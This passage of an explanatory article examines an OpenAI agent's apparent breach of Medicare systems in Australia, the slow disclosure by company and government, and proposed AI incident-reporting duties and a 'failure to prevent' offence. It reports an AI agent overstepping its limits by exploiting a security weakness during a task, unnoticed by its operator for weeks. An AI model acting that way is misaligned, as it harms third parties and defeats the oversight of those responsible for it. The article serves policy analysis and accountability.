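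It did so on 10 September by emailing an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and began to assess the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, but the prime minister's office did not hear of it for another four days.

OpenAI had a much better opportunity to disclose the incident when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September. Altman did not raise it, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. OpenAI's staff had used AI to write parts of the email, although people checked it before sending it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary committee that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner. Albanese said it had taken "way too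 long", according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026).

The delay mattered because the agency couldn't repair a weakness it didn't know about. OpenAI could switch off its agent, but that would not stop anyone else from exploiting the same weakness. A company that discovers such an incident therefore has a duty to warn the victim even after its own machine has stopped.

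On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered but did not publish. One recommendation was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Accepting this recommendation created no duty to report and set no starting date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

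A strict deadline would have removed most of the 29 days that OpenAI waited, and a better channel could have saved several of the nine days inside the government. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. A reporting law could even discourage companies from reviewing old runs, since a company that never reviews them has nothing to report. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes the government's plan to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. This would reduce the danger, but requiring companies to monitor agents while they run would do more.

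The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit it if an AI model it had developed did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would presumably not need to show that an employee intended or foresaw the particular act. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

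His comparison with a gun fits a company that gives agents internet access without watching them, because the company can check what they are doing, just as a gun owner can check the chamber. The comparison fits less well when a company has monitored and tested its agents thoroughly and one of them still does something nobody had imagined. The words "reasonable steps" would allow a court to acquit that company for being unlucky rather than careless.

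OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty in Australia for the Medicare breach. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.
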